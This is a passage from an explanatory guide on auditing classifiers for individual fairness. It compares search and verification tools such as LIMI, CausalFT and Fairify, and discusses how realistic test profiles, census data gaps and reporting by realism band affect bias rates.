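SG, also called SymbGen, finds seeds more systematically. It builds a small decision tree that imitates the model near a given input. For a married man who works 24 hours, the tree might contain a path that approves husbands who work at least 20 but under 30 hours. SG reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) to produce a profile that fits, such as a single man who works 24 hours. By reversing conditions in turn, it reaches every branch of the tree. This technique, symbolic execution, comes from ordinary software testing. Its weakness here is that the tree may imitate the model poorly.

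An auditor who can see inside a neural network can use its gradients instead. Two applicants get different decisions when the cut-off lies between their scores. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50, a man scores 0.70 and the matching woman scores 0.66, so both get the loan. If the gradient shows that working one hour less lowers both scores by 0.02, the program can subtract nine hours from each applicant. The scores fall to 0.52 and 0.48, and only the man gets the loan. ADF brought this kind of search to neural networks. EIDIG made it faster by carrying over part of each step's direction into the next and by calculating gradients less often in the local stage. NeuronFair calculates them only for the neurons that seem to contribute most to the bias.

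ExpGA, the tool from *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), works without gradients. It uses an explanation method to pick promising starting profiles, then creates new ones by mixing their features and making random changes.

In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared six of these tools with their own, LIMI. They ran each tool for up to an hour on neural networks trained on four datasets: US census incomes, German credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing, and US medical spending. They tested some networks for more than one attribute, which made seven runs per tool.

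| Tool | How it searches | Access to the model | Discriminatory inputs found, average of seven runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | random seeds, then their neighbours | queries | 2,451 |
| SG | solver and imitation tree | queries | 8,121 |
| ADF | gradients | weights | 7,987 |
| EIDIG | gradients with momentum | weights | 8,222 |
| NeuronFair | gradients of selected neurons | weights | 8,301 |
| ExpGA | genetic algorithm | queries | 49,981 |
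| LIMI | sampling along an estimated boundary | queries | 149,711 |

Like Themis, all these tools switch only the sensitive attribute, so the pairs they report as evidence of bias can include a woman listed as a "husband". Sex and "husband" are strongly linked, but an average over a dozen features can hide this. Xiao and colleagues report such an average, a low correlation of 0.09 between the sensitive attributes and the other features in the census data. Before counting a pair, the auditor should rebuild it under the written matching rule and submit it again.

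### LIMI: jumping to the decision boundary

The earlier tools approach the cut-off in many small steps. LIMI estimates where it lies and gets there in one. For this it uses a generator, a neural network that learns from real records how to turn lists of random numbers into artificial people. Each list is a point in what researchers call the generator's latent space. Earlier research on generators suggests that a nearly flat boundary in this space can separate people with a yes-or-no property from people without it. Xiao and colleagues apply this to the property of getting a favourable decision:

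1. Train the generator on the data that the tested model learned from. This took about 13 minutes per dataset.
2. Draw a million points z, turn each into a person, and record the model's decision and score.
3. Drop the points where the model's confidence in its decision is below 70 percent. From the rest, assemble 50,000 approved and 50,000 refused cases, repeating some if there are too few.
4. Fit a flat boundary w·z + b = 0 between the two groups, where w is a list of weights and b a constant.
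5. Move each of the million points straight to the boundary: z₀ = z − w(w·z + b)/(w·w).
6. Add a candidate on each side, z₀ + λw/|w| and z₀ − λw/|w|, where |w| is the length of w and λ is a step size, normally 0.3.
7. Turn the three candidates into people and switch the sensitive attribute of each in turn, stopping at the first one whose decision changes.

With only two random numbers per person, the boundary might have w = (3, 4) and b = −5. For the point z = (3, 4), w·z + b is 20 and w·w is 25, so LIMI subtracts 0.8 × (3, 4) from z and gets (0.6, 0.8). The two other candidates are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

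The extra candidates help because the model's real boundary curves away from the flat estimate. Without them (λ = 0), LIMI found 73,315 discriminatory inputs on average, about half as many. The estimate itself matters more. On the census data, testing only points on the estimated boundary gave 56,637 discriminatory inputs on average, compared with 8,418 when the researchers placed the boundary at random.

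LIMI needs a million queries before it tests the first pair, and it needs scores as well as decisions. That is easy for an auditor with a copy of the model, but unworkable on a site like the Italian insurance website, which blocked automatic queries. The auditor also needs enough data to train the generator. LIMI's designers mainly wanted to produce more natural test cases, which the next section discusses.

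The method also works for photographs. Xiao and colleagues fitted a second boundary between male and female faces and reflected each point across it to get the matching picture. In an hour they ran 50,000 tests on a program that detects smiles and found about 5,000 discriminatory pairs. In their examples, the program recognised a smile in the woman's picture but not in the man's. However, the reflection may also have changed the expression, which is a common problem with edited faces. In that case, the program could have been right.

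### CausalFT: steering the search with a related feature

CausalFT, the tool that *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* introduced in 2025, is an addition to the other search tools. It builds on the observation that a sensitive attribute often affects decisions together with one particular feature. In a network trained on census data, for example, the effect of age depended strongly on marital status but much less on education. CausalFT looks for such a feature and uses it to guide the search:

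1. Estimate a causal graph from the training data, that is, a diagram of which features influence which. List the features that the sensitive attribute influences directly.
2. Score each listed feature. If s is the sensitive attribute, c the listed feature and y the favourable outcome, the score is θ times the average of |P(y | do(s = α)) − P(y | do(c = β))| over the possible values α and β. "Do" means setting a feature to a value, and θ is the strength of the link between s and c in the graph. Choose the feature with the highest score.
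3. Treat the chosen feature as if it were sensitive too. The starting pairs may now differ in either feature or both, and the underlying tool, such as ADF or ExpGA, changes only the remaining ones.
4. Repair the pairs that differ in the chosen feature. For each, look in the test data for a record that differs from one member only in the sensitive attribute and gets a different decision. If there is none, discard the pair.

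For law students, with race as the sensitive attribute, the admission test was the clear choice because it scored 4.75 and the next-highest feature scored 2.29.

The causal graph doesn't have to be correct, because CausalFT uses it only to decide where to search and still checks each final pair against the model. In the graph for the census data, for example, marital status influences sex, which makes no sense as a causal claim. A bad graph makes the search less productive, but it doesn't cause CausalFT to report a fair decision as discriminatory.

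The evaluation covered 18 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, six search tools, four models and three measures, for 1,296 cases in total. CausalFT gave significantly better results in 1,209 of them, or 93 percent. In one case, it raised the number of discriminatory profiles among 10,000 generated from 3,020 to 3,440. In a few others, it made results worse. On the census data with sex as the sensitive attribute, for example, it reduced the number ExpGA found from 2,670 to 2,490.

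The 93 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the 1,296 cases come from only 432 comparisons, each scored in three ways. Two of the three measures are group gaps among the generated profiles, which are weak evidence of gaps among real people. A comparison with a simpler method, which chooses the related feature by correlation, is more informative. The two methods chose the same feature for six of the 18 combinations, so their results were the same in 432 of the 1,296 cases. The causal choice did significantly better in 831 of the other 864 cases. The added running time was at most about 270 seconds.

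Each counted pair is supposed to include a record from the test data, but the reported counts don't fit this rule. The German credit data provide 300 such records, so if sex has two values, at most 300 pairs can combine a test record with a copy that differs only in sex. The tools reportedly produced more than 2,400 pairs on average, even without CausalFT. They must have applied the rule more loosely, so an auditor shouldn't assume that every pair includes a real person's record.

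### What a count of pairs means

LIMI's average of 149,711 discriminatory inputs doesn't measure how biased the networks are, because the inputs don't represent a population of applicants. The average can't be used to work out how many applicants a model would treat differently, or what share of them. Dividing it by the million starting points wouldn't give a useful rate either, because LIMI moves all of those points to where the decision is most likely to flip.

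The count also depends on how many different inputs can show the same fault. In the loan model, the rule that women over 60 must work 45 hours produces 600 discriminatory pairs, one for each combination of age (61 to 80), hours (30 to 44) and marital status (married or single). If the lender adds a question about which of 20 districts the applicant lives in, and the model ignores the answer, the count rises to 12,000 even though the rule and the people it affects haven't changed.

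Searching near the cut-off also exaggerates small effects. Suppose a model adds 0.001 to every man's score and approves anyone with at least 0.5. Only women who score between 0.499 and 0.5 are denied a loan because of this. There may be hardly any such women among real applicants, but a search tool can construct thousands of them.

A tool finds more discriminatory pairs if it is better tuned or searches longer, though longer searches stop helping once it runs out of new pairs. When Xiao and colleagues varied only LIMI's step size λ, the count for sex in the census network ranged from 38,974 to 89,348. The count also depends on the speed of the tested model. On random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, LIMI found an average of only 10,780 discriminatory inputs, at one to four per second, before its hour ran out. The forests may have been fairer than the neural networks,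 or may just have taken longer to run.

Even within one model, the number of discriminatory inputs a tool finds can be a misleading measure of how much each attribute matters. For a random forest trained on census data, ExpGA found 10,283 discriminatory inputs for sex and 286 for race, while LIMI found 13,360 and 10,398 for the same forest. Xiao and colleagues attribute ExpGA's weak results to its dependence on an explanation method that sometimes explains the model badly. On another type of model, Aequitas and SG found no discriminatory inputs in the census data, which the researchers treat as a failure of the tools.

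The auditor should report how many pairs the search found, along with the tool, its settings, the number of queries and the running time. The pairs should also be grouped by the rule they seem to reveal. One confirmed pair is enough to show that the model can treat two matching people differently. To estimate how often it does so, the auditor needs a sample chosen independently of the search.

### Proving that no discriminatory pair exists

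A search can miss discriminatory pairs that exist. For small neural networks, a solver can sometimes prove that there are none. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes a tool that takes the network's weights and uses a solver to look for two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute but get different decisions. The solver either finds such a pair, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.

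Each neuron in these networks is either active or inactive, depending on the input, so with n neurons the solver may have to consider 2ⁿ cases. Fairify reduces this number by dividing the inputs into regions and removing the neurons that can't become active in each region. Suppose a neuron calculates 0.5 × hours − 0.2 × age − 5 and is active only if the result is positive. In the region of people aged 50 to 70 who work up to 20 hours, the highest possible result is 0.5 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 − 5 = −5. Fairify can therefore drop the neuron for that region without affecting any decision, which halves the maximum number of cases there.

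Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Without these simplifications, the solver settled only one of them in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 with a limit of 30 minutes each, and in all 19 it found a discriminatory pair. It didn't prove any complete network fair, but it did prove that many regions contained no such pair. These are six of the results:

| Network | Attribute | Neurons | Regions with a pair | Regions proved free of pairs | Regions tried but not settled | Share of all regions settled |
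|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, GC4 | sex | 24 | 2 | 199 | 0 | 100% |
| German credit, GC3 | sex | 23 | 195 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Bank marketing, BM6 | age | 35 | 156 | 354 | 0 | 100% |
| Bank marketing, BM4 | age | 318 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 6.08% |
| Census income, AC1 | race | 45 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 0.14% |
| Census income, AC4 | race | 221 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.00% |

The first two networks are almost the same size and both have discriminatory pairs, but one has them in only two regions and the other in nearly all regions. The number of regions doesn't measure the share of the population in them, though, because two regions could contain most of a bank's customers.

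For rare combinations, the most useful option is to restrict the search to one region. An auditor could ask whether sex ever changes the decision for people over 60 who work 30 to 44 hours. If the solver proves that it doesn't, the result holds for every such profile, including those that appear in no dataset. Random sampling can't establish this unless it covers them all.

Some of Fairify's proofs apply only to a reduced version of the network. If the solver makes no progress on a region for 100 seconds, the tool also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated inputs and looked unlikely to matter. Those neurons might still become active for some other input, so the proof may not hold for the original network. To benefit from it, the owner would have to use the reduced network instead.

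PyFair, a more recent tool, explores a network one path at a time. In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) join two copies of the network into one that takes a person's ordinary features and two values of the sensitive attribute, and outputs 1 if the copies disagree. PyFair runs this double network on an actual input and records which neurons are active. It then uses a solver to find an input that changes this pattern, and repeats the process. If it tries every possible pattern without getting a 1, it has proved that no discriminatory pair exists.

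Huang and colleagues used a simpler version that starts from individual records and found discriminatory pairs in 23 of the same 25 networks, compared with Fairify's 19. Some of these runs took far longer than Fairify's 30 minutes. For the network GC4, the program tried 1,500 records over more than 14 hours and found no pairs, although Fairify had found pairs in two regions. In four of the bank marketing networks, repeated random sampling of records gave a bias rate of zero, but both solver-based tools found pairs.

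PyFair has produced few proofs so far. Huang and colleagues tried it on five German credit networks that they had altered to ignore age. It proved two of them fair within the 1,800-second limit, one in 40 seconds and the other in 1,798. It timed out on the three larger networks, which had 64 neurons or more. All five were very easy cases, because inspecting the weights is enough to see that the networks ignore age.

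A proof also holds only under the constraints the auditor gives the solver. If the auditor forgets to specify that a person has exactly one marital status, the solver may return someone who is both married and single. It will also return female husbands unless the constraints exclude them. The proof applies to a mathematical description of the network, which may differ slightly from the running software because computers round numbers.

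### Retraining on the pairs

Developers can use the pairs to repair the model by giving both members of each pair the same correct answer, adding them to the training data and retraining it. Aequitas already offered this kind of retraining, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019).

Xiao and colleagues enlarged each dataset by 30 percent with LIMI's discriminatory inputs and retrained the models. This lowered the share of profiles that flip by 46 percent on average for random profiles and by 33 percent for recorded people, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. The gap between groups in favourable decisions shrank much less, and retraining with other tools' results sometimes widened it. In the bank marketing network, for example, retraining on ExpGA's results widened the gap between age groups from 23 to 28 percentage points.

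The loss of accuracy can be larger. In the experiments with CausalFT, retraining greatly reduced the number of discriminatory pairs that the tool could find afterwards, but some neural networks lost more than five percentage points of accuracy, while simpler models lost only about one. Accuracy here means agreement with historical records, which may reflect discrimination, so part of the loss could be desirable.

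Retraining doesn't remove every discriminatory pair. Huang and colleagues examined a census network in which 9.33 percent of sampled people got a different decision when their sensitive attributes changed. Retraining lowered this to 2.61 percent with ADF and to 1.00 and 1.24 percent with two versions of EIDIG. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in each of the three retrained networks, after searches of four to seven hours. After retraining, the auditor should search again with a different tool from the one that supplied the training pairs, because the model may have learned to handle only the kind of input that the first tool produces.

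### Choosing a method

The best tool depends partly on whether time or queries are limited. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues that limited time, ExpGA found 40,877 discriminatory inputs for sex in the census network and NeuronFair found 12,791. In the experiments with CausalFT, which limited each tool to 10,000 profiles, NeuronFair found 3,250 on a similar network and ExpGA found 2,670. ExpGA tests profiles faster because NeuronFair spends more time choosing each one. NeuronFair is therefore the better choice for an auditor who has the network's weights but can run only a limited number of tests.

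| What the auditor has | Suitable method | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only, a few thousand queries | Chosen pairs, or random sampling as in Themis | Examples, or a rate for random profiles |
| Queries and sample data, about 10,000 queries or more | SG or ExpGA, with CausalFT if training data are available | Many examples |
| Scores, sample data and more than a million queries | LIMI | Many examples that resemble real records |
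| The weights of a neural network | NeuronFair or EIDIG, with CausalFT if training data are available | Many examples from fewer tests |
| The weights of a network with a few dozen neurons | Fairify or PyFair | An example, or a proof that a region has none |

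## Keeping test cases realistic

A search tool can return thousands of discriminatory pairs in an hour, and some of them will describe people who couldn't exist or couldn't have applied. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that approves a loan for a 10-year-old. A lender will dismiss such a case, and perhaps the rest of the list with it. Auditors therefore apply realism constraints, but strict constraints often begin by removing the unusual people the auditor built the test for.

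### Hard rules

The simplest constraint is a list of conditions that every profile must meet. For example, no profile should show someone working more than 168 hours a week, and a loan audit should exclude ten-year-olds because lenders can't normally make binding loan contracts with them. Other rules follow from how the data are encoded. The Adult census data give each person's education as both a label and a number, and each of the 16 labels goes with exactly one number, so the two must match in every profile. A program can check a million profiles against such rules quickly, and anyone who disputes a rejection can see which rule caused it.

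A rule can exclude realistic test cases when its author mistakes what is usual for what is necessary. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), which is about generating artificial tables, lists some rules for the Adult dataset. One requires husbands and wives to be or have been married, which follows from the meaning of the words. Another requires anyone with a master's degree or a doctorate to be at least 22, which is true of all but a few prodigies. The list also bars self-employed people from being an "own-child", the label for someone who lives in a parent's household. That rule excludes a self-employed electrician of 30 who lives with her parents, so an auditor who adopted it would not test how a model treats people like her.

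### Distance and outlier scores

Many profiles break no rule but still look far-fetched. An auditor can grade them by their distance from the nearest real record, but this method can rate a contradictory profile as more realistic than one that is merely unusual. Suppose that a distance of 1 represents ten years of age, ten weekly working hours, or any difference in a category such as sex or occupation. For an 81-year-old wife who works 50 hours a week, the nearest record might be a wife of 66 who works 40 hours, at a distance of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A female husband copied from a real man's record is at a distance of only 1, because only the sex differs. Any cut-off that admits the 81-year-old therefore admits the contradictory record too. The auditor can change the weights, but a copy with one altered feature will usually stay close to its original.

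Outlier scores instead estimate how rare a profile's features are, alone or together. *Beauty and Brains* (Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes, 2015) introduces a score that looks for two patterns that are each common but hardly ever occur together. Of the 48,842 records in Adult, it ranked a woman listed as a husband as the most anomalous, followed by three men listed as wives. The data do contain a female husband, then, but only one, and she doesn't show up in the histogram that Yu and colleagues' tool draws for its users. An older outlier score ranked the same four records 115th, 148th, 89th and 4,090th. Discarding the 100 most anomalous records would remove all four under the newer score, but only one under the older score.

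Neither score distinguishes an error from a rare but real combination of features. When Bertens and colleagues scored a table of 101 animals, the platypus ranked first because it was the only egg-laying mammal there, so using the score to filter out errors would have removed a real animal.

The same can happen to loan applicants. The 45-hour rule affected only 50 of the invented lender's 10,000 female applicants. If the auditor dropped the most unusual 1 percent of the 10,000, all 50 could be among the 100 women removed, and the audit would miss the rule.

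### Sampling from a generative model

An auditor can draw profiles from a generator trained on real records, as LIMI does, instead of filtering out bad ones. The generator combines features in roughly the proportions found in the data, but it can still break rules that have no exceptions. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports how often three trained generators mismatched the two education columns in Adult, one a label and the other a number. Each generator produced 32,561 artificial people. REaLTabFormer mismatched the columns for about three people, TabDiff for about 62 people, and TabTreeFormer for 61 percent of them. TabTreeFormer's output contained exactly 16 combinations of label and number, as the real data do, so counting the combinations alone would not have revealed the errors. The auditor should therefore apply the hard rules to generated profiles as well.

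Profiles that look normal one at a time may not fit together. *Animarium* (2026) describes artificial populations for several Italian cities, including 390,098 people for Bologna. Between 18 and 25 percent were "incoherent married", meaning the generator had marked them as married but no suitable household had a place for a spouse. The generator had no constraint requiring people to marry in pairs. This wouldn't matter for a model that uses only one person's features, but it would for a lender that assesses couples.

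Realistic test cases are hardest to generate for rare combinations of features, because a generator needs examples to learn from. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that LIMI depends on a well-trained generator, and for German credit they had only 600 records. If a file of that size contains no self-employed woman over 60, the generator has to infer what such women are like from other people's records.

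### The naturalness score

To compare LIMI with other tools, Xiao and colleagues used a measure called Average Tabular Naturalness. It rates how closely a whole set of generated profiles resembles the real data:

naturalness = ½ × (mean column score + mean pair score).

A column score compares the distribution of one feature in the generated and real data. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the score is 1 − ½ Σ|g − r|, where g and r are a category's shares of the generated and real data, and the sum runs over all categories. For a numerical feature such as age, it is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 50 percent of real people but 70 percent of generated people are under 40, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the score is 0.8.

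A pair score measures whether two features are related in the same way in both sets. For two numerical features, the score is 1 minus half the difference between their correlation in one set and their correlation in the other. For any other pair, the categorical formula is applied to combinations of values, such as "female and single".

The real population in the next table is 1,000 people, each described by two features, sex and relationship. The second set includes five female husbands, and the third contains only the real women.

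| | Real population | Set with five female husbands | Real women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male husbands | 400 | 395 | 0 |
| Female husbands | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Female wives | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Single men | 250 | 255 | 0 |
| Single women | 250 | 245 | 250 |
| Mean column score | 100% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Pair score | 100% | 99% | 35% |
| Naturalness | 100% | 99.5% | 41% |

The set with five contradictory records gets an almost perfect score, while the set of real women gets 41 percent because it contains no men. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular case is realistic. Auditors who test rare combinations must also concentrate on one group, which lowers the score even when the records are real.

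For each tool, Xiao and colleagues drew as many discriminatory inputs as the original dataset had records, calculated the score, and averaged it over ten draws. In seven runs on neural networks, LIMI scored between 80 and 83 percent, and the six other tools scored between 41 and 74 percent. The three that use gradients (ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair) each averaged about 69 percent, while Aequitas averaged 58, ExpGA 55 and SG 49. LIMI's lead is plausible because it stays within what its generator has learned, while the other tools change features directly. LIMI also ranked first on two other measures of realism, one based on distance to the nearest record.

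The comparison still favours LIMI somewhat, because its generator was trained to imitate the same data that the score uses as its reference. LIMI's 80 percent also doesn't mean that 80 percent of its cases are realistic. Even a perfect sampler would probably score below 100 percent, since people whose decisions flip are not a random sample of the population. LIMI stores only the generated person, not the copy with the sex or race switched, so a set of ordinary husbands could score well even if every copy was a female husband.

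### Human judgement

People can recognise a plausible case that no dataset contains. Many reviewers would know someone self-employed who lives with their parents, and would immediately reject the rule that excludes such people. But reviewers also disagree, as the students surveyed by Yu and colleagues did, and their tools can influence them. Yu and colleagues' tool shows a histogram of how often each value occurs within a group, to help users decide which values are possible, so a reviewer who relies on it to judge an unusual profile is again relying on the data.

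An auditor can reduce these problems by hiding the model's decisions from the reviewers, asking at least two people about each profile, and mixing in some real records. If the reviewers call many of the real records unrealistic, their standard is too strict. Reviewers work slowly, so the auditor should save them for the profiles that rules and scores leave in doubt.

### How the mix of profiles changes the rate

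How realistic the test cases are also affects the share of pairs an audit reports as discriminatory. Before retraining their neural networks, Xiao and colleagues measured how often switching an attribute changed the decision, first for randomly generated inputs and then for the people in the original data.

| Network | Attribute | Random inputs | Recorded people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (Adult) | race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
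| Census income (Adult) | age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| German credit | sex | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German credit | age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| Bank marketing | age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical spending | sex | 7.8% | 11.7% |

Random inputs gave a lower rate of bias than records of real people every time, and less than half the rate for the census networks, so unrealistic inputs understated bias here rather than exaggerating it. This may be because a trained model's cut-off tends to lie close to most real records, as earlier research cited by Xiao and colleagues suggests, so a small change to a record alters the decision for more real people. That wouldn't explain why the two rates are almost equal for age in the German credit network.

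The rate is Σ P(x)d(x), where P(x) is the share of test cases with profile x, and d(x) is 1 if switching the attribute changes the decision and 0 otherwise. The model determines d, and the auditor chooses P. In the invented loan model, the rate is 12 percent if every possible profile counts equally. Among an ordinary lender's customers, the lower bar for husbands might produce discriminatory pairs for 3 percent and the higher bar for older women for another 1 percent, for a rate of 4 percent. At a lender that specialises in older part-time workers, those figures might be 10 and 15 percent, for a rate of 25 percent.

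Social scientists have the same problem in conjoint experiments, in which people choose between invented profiles whose features vary at random. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88 percent of such studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 gave every value of a feature the same probability. They reanalysed one in which 1,583 people each chose ten times between two political candidates described by 13 features. Before weighting, being a woman changed support for a congressional candidate by −0.09 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. But two thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral on abortion or supported abortion rights, compared with three of 296 real Republican legislators. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real Congress, being a woman reduced support for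 Republican candidates and increased it for Democratic ones.

The weights made little difference for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other features. The mix of profiles matters when the effect varies between them and the test cases differ from the target population. An auditor looking for bias at particular feature combinations should expect both conditions to hold.

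Even after researchers delete absurd profiles, such as a doctor who never went to college, the remaining profiles can still be in the wrong proportions. Researchers can draw profiles in their real proportions, or test a broader mix and weight the results afterwards. Weighting is better for auditing rare combinations, because the auditor can test each combination often enough to measure bias and still weight its results by how common it is.

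Sometimes the auditor knows how common each value is but not how often values occur together. In that case, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing each feature separately, on the assumption that no effect depends on three or more features jointly. The 45-hour rule depends on sex, age and hours, so an auditor who draws features this way could badly misjudge it.

An audit can also legitimately target a mix of profiles that doesn't match a population of real people. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe an experiment on tax proposals that had no chance of becoming law but were essential for testing a theory. An auditor may likewise want to know what a model does with profiles that nobody has yet submitted. The audit report should then state which mix of profiles the rate applies to.

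### People missing from the data

Distance scores, outlier scores and generators all learn from data what counts as realistic, so they treat people missing from the data as unrealistic. *DAGnosis* (2024), a paper on finding inconsistent records, deliberately creates this situation in one experiment. It removes low-income women from the training part of the Adult dataset, puts between 1,000 and 9,000 of them in the test part, and counts them as the inconsistencies to be found. Nothing was wrong with these women's records, which were inconsistent only with a training set that left them out.

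Adult also has gaps. Barry Becker extracted it from the Census Bureau's 1994 data and, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* page, kept only people over 16 who worked at least some hours and had more than a minimal income. The data therefore exclude retired people who no longer work at all, though many of them apply for loans. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that the source was a survey, not the full census taken every ten years, and reports that peculiarities of the dataset limit how far results based on it apply elsewhere.

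Same-sex couples are a less visible gap because the Census Bureau used to edit them out of its data. In the 1990 census, it treated a "husband/wife" of the same sex as a contradiction and in most cases changed that person's recorded sex, according to *The Measurement of Same Sex Unmarried Partner Couples*. By the late 1990s, it usually relabelled the spouse as an unmarried partner. Published files contained only the edited answers. *Unbinding the Ties* (1999), a paper by Bureau staff, examined unedited answers from a trial census. In Sacramento, 360 of the 49,942 couples who called themselves married were of the same sex, as were 849 of 109,571 in and around Columbia, South Carolina.

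The paper describes such editing as the Bureau's practice in its surveys but doesn't name the 1994 survey, so the Bureau probably edited the records in Adult in a similar way. The female husband and the three male wives could be same-sex spouses whom the editing missed, or clerical errors. Adult doesn't link people to their partners, so there is no way to tell from the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that Adult's records may be traceable to the original survey, but the public version of that survey probably contains edited answers too.

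An auditor who bans female husbands and male wives because only four of the 48,842 records fit those descriptions may exclude people in same-sex marriages. Whether the ban excludes a man married to a man depends on how the form assigns the label. If it lists every married man as a husband, the ban doesn't affect him. If it lists the spouse of any male householder as a wife, a man married to the householder becomes a male wife and is excluded. When a form covers both partners, a rule that every husband has a wife excludes all married same-sex couples. The U.S. Census Bureau's *For First Time, Same-Sex Couples In Current Population Survey Tables* reports 543,000 such households. A constraint learned from records collected in 1994, when no US state allowed these marriages, would exclude people a lender may be lending to today.

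The Bureau did have reason to suspect these records. Opposite-sex married couples are more than 100 times as numerous as same-sex ones, so if one in 1,000 of them ticked the wrong box for sex, they would add some 61,000 false same-sex couples. Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022), in *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, used first names to estimate how often this happened in another large survey. In 2013, 44 percent of the couples recorded as same-sex and married included someone whose name didn't fit the recorded sex. The figure fell to 19 percent by 2018, probably because more people answered online, where a message asked them to check. It fell to 3 percent in 2019, after the Bureau introduced separate answers for same-sex and opposite-sex spouses and more thorough checks. The Bureau removed most of the errors without removing the couples, mainly by asking people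 to confirm their answers.

Newer datasets have the same gap. None of the 4,525 couples in the survey behind *Animarium* were same-sex, so its artificial cities have no same-sex couples either. If one couple in 1,000 were same-sex, a sample of this size would include none only about 1 percent of the time. The survey therefore probably failed to record such couples, and *Animarium* rightly describes their absence as a limit of the source. An auditor who drew every test case from these populations could not test how a model treats same-sex couples.

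### Reporting results by realism band

Auditors can avoid many of these errors by sorting pairs into bands according to how realistic they are, and reporting the results for every band. Deleting doubtful cases would hide the decisions that the auditor made about who counts as realistic. The procedure has five steps, and the auditor should finish the first four before looking at the model's decisions:

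1. Write hard rules based on facts about the world, such as arithmetic, definitions and laws. Next to each rule, note the fact behind it, and drop the rule if anyone can think of a real exception.
2. Run the rules on real records. Any record that breaks a rule is either an error or evidence against the rule, so ask whoever holds the records to check. In Adult, a rule about husbands and wives would flag four people.
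3. Score the remaining profiles with at least two methods, since outlier scores can disagree as widely as they did about those four. Score both members of each pair, and let the less realistic one determine the band.
4. Look for outside evidence about combinations that are missing from the data, for example in a census or from people who know the group concerned.
5. Submit all the pairs and report the results for each band, together with the rules and cut-offs.

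With invented results for a loan model, the report might include this table:

| Band | What places a pair in it | Pairs tested | Discriminatory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Both combinations of features occur in the data | 4,000 | 160 (4%) |
| Supported | At least one combination is missing from the data, but outside evidence confirms that such people exist | 1,500 | 180 (12%) |
| Uncertain | The pair breaks no rule, but nobody has found evidence that such people exist | 2,500 | 400 (16%) |
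| Impossible | At least one member breaks a hard rule | 500 | 150 (30%) |

For the recorded band, the auditor should compare broad categories, such as "over 60" and "30 to 44 hours", because many exact combinations of real features occur only once. Reviewers can use the scores from step 3 to sort the uncertain band and start with the most plausible pairs.

If the auditor had deleted every pair missing from the data, the report would have given a rate of 4 percent and omitted 180 discriminatory pairs that describe people known to exist. Pooling all the pairs would have given 10.5 percent, a figure that depends mainly on how many pairs of each kind the auditor happened to build. With separate bands, a lender who thinks a group of pairs is in the wrong band can move it and recalculate the rates.

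## What a result on an unrealistic input proves

Suppose an auditor submits two single applicants who are 130 years old and work 40 hours a week, and the invented loan model approves the man but refuses the woman. The lender will correctly object that nobody is 130, and the auditor will correctly reply that the model's decision depended on sex. The pair proves that f(a, z) ≠ f(a′, z) for one z that describes nobody, but people disagree about what follows for real applicants.

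### The case for realistic inputs

If no applicant can ever have the features in a discriminatory pair, the fault denies nobody a loan, and the lender would do better to work on faults that do. Unrealistic tests can also raise false alarms, which de Souza Santos and colleagues mention among the remaining difficulties of fairness testing.

Training controls a model's output only where there are training records. Suppose a lender records monthly income twice, once as the applicant states it (x₁) and once from a payslip (x₂), and the two always agree in its files. Both are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The formulas f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂) then give every recorded applicant the same score, because x₁ − x₂ is always zero. The two formulas fit the records equally well, so training could produce either.

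For a constructed applicant with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, however, the short formula gives 0 and the long one gives −5. The −5 is arbitrary, because replacing the 5 in the long formula with 500 would change it to −500 without changing any recorded applicant's score. In census data, sex and "husband" match almost as reliably as x₁ and x₂ do here, so a model's score for a female husband can be just as arbitrary.

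In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out that a model can make no errors on its training and test data and still be badly wrong elsewhere. They argue that we should characterise a model mainly by its behaviour on realistic data.

### The case for going further

A regulator would probably tell a bank to drop a written policy of refusing women over 110, even if the bank had never applied it. The policy shows that the bank is willing to treat sex as a reason for refusal. Nobody writes the rules of a trained model, so a similar pattern in its outputs may not show that anyone was willing to do this. But testing a model on an extreme input can still expose a rule that also applies to ordinary people.

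The auditor can check this by changing the impossible feature step by step until the profile is realistic. As the auditor lowers the age of the two 130-year-olds one year at a time, the model keeps approving the man and refusing the woman until they are 60. The impossible pair has therefore led the auditor to the rule that women over 60 must work 45 hours. For the female husband that Yu and colleagues examined, the difference vanished as soon as the record said "wife", so that profile did not reveal a rule that affects realistic profiles.

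How often an extreme probe leads to a real fault depends on the model. A linear model gives each feature the same weight everywhere, so any difference between its scores for a man and a woman at age 130 must also exist at age 64. A large neural network may behave differently at the two ages.

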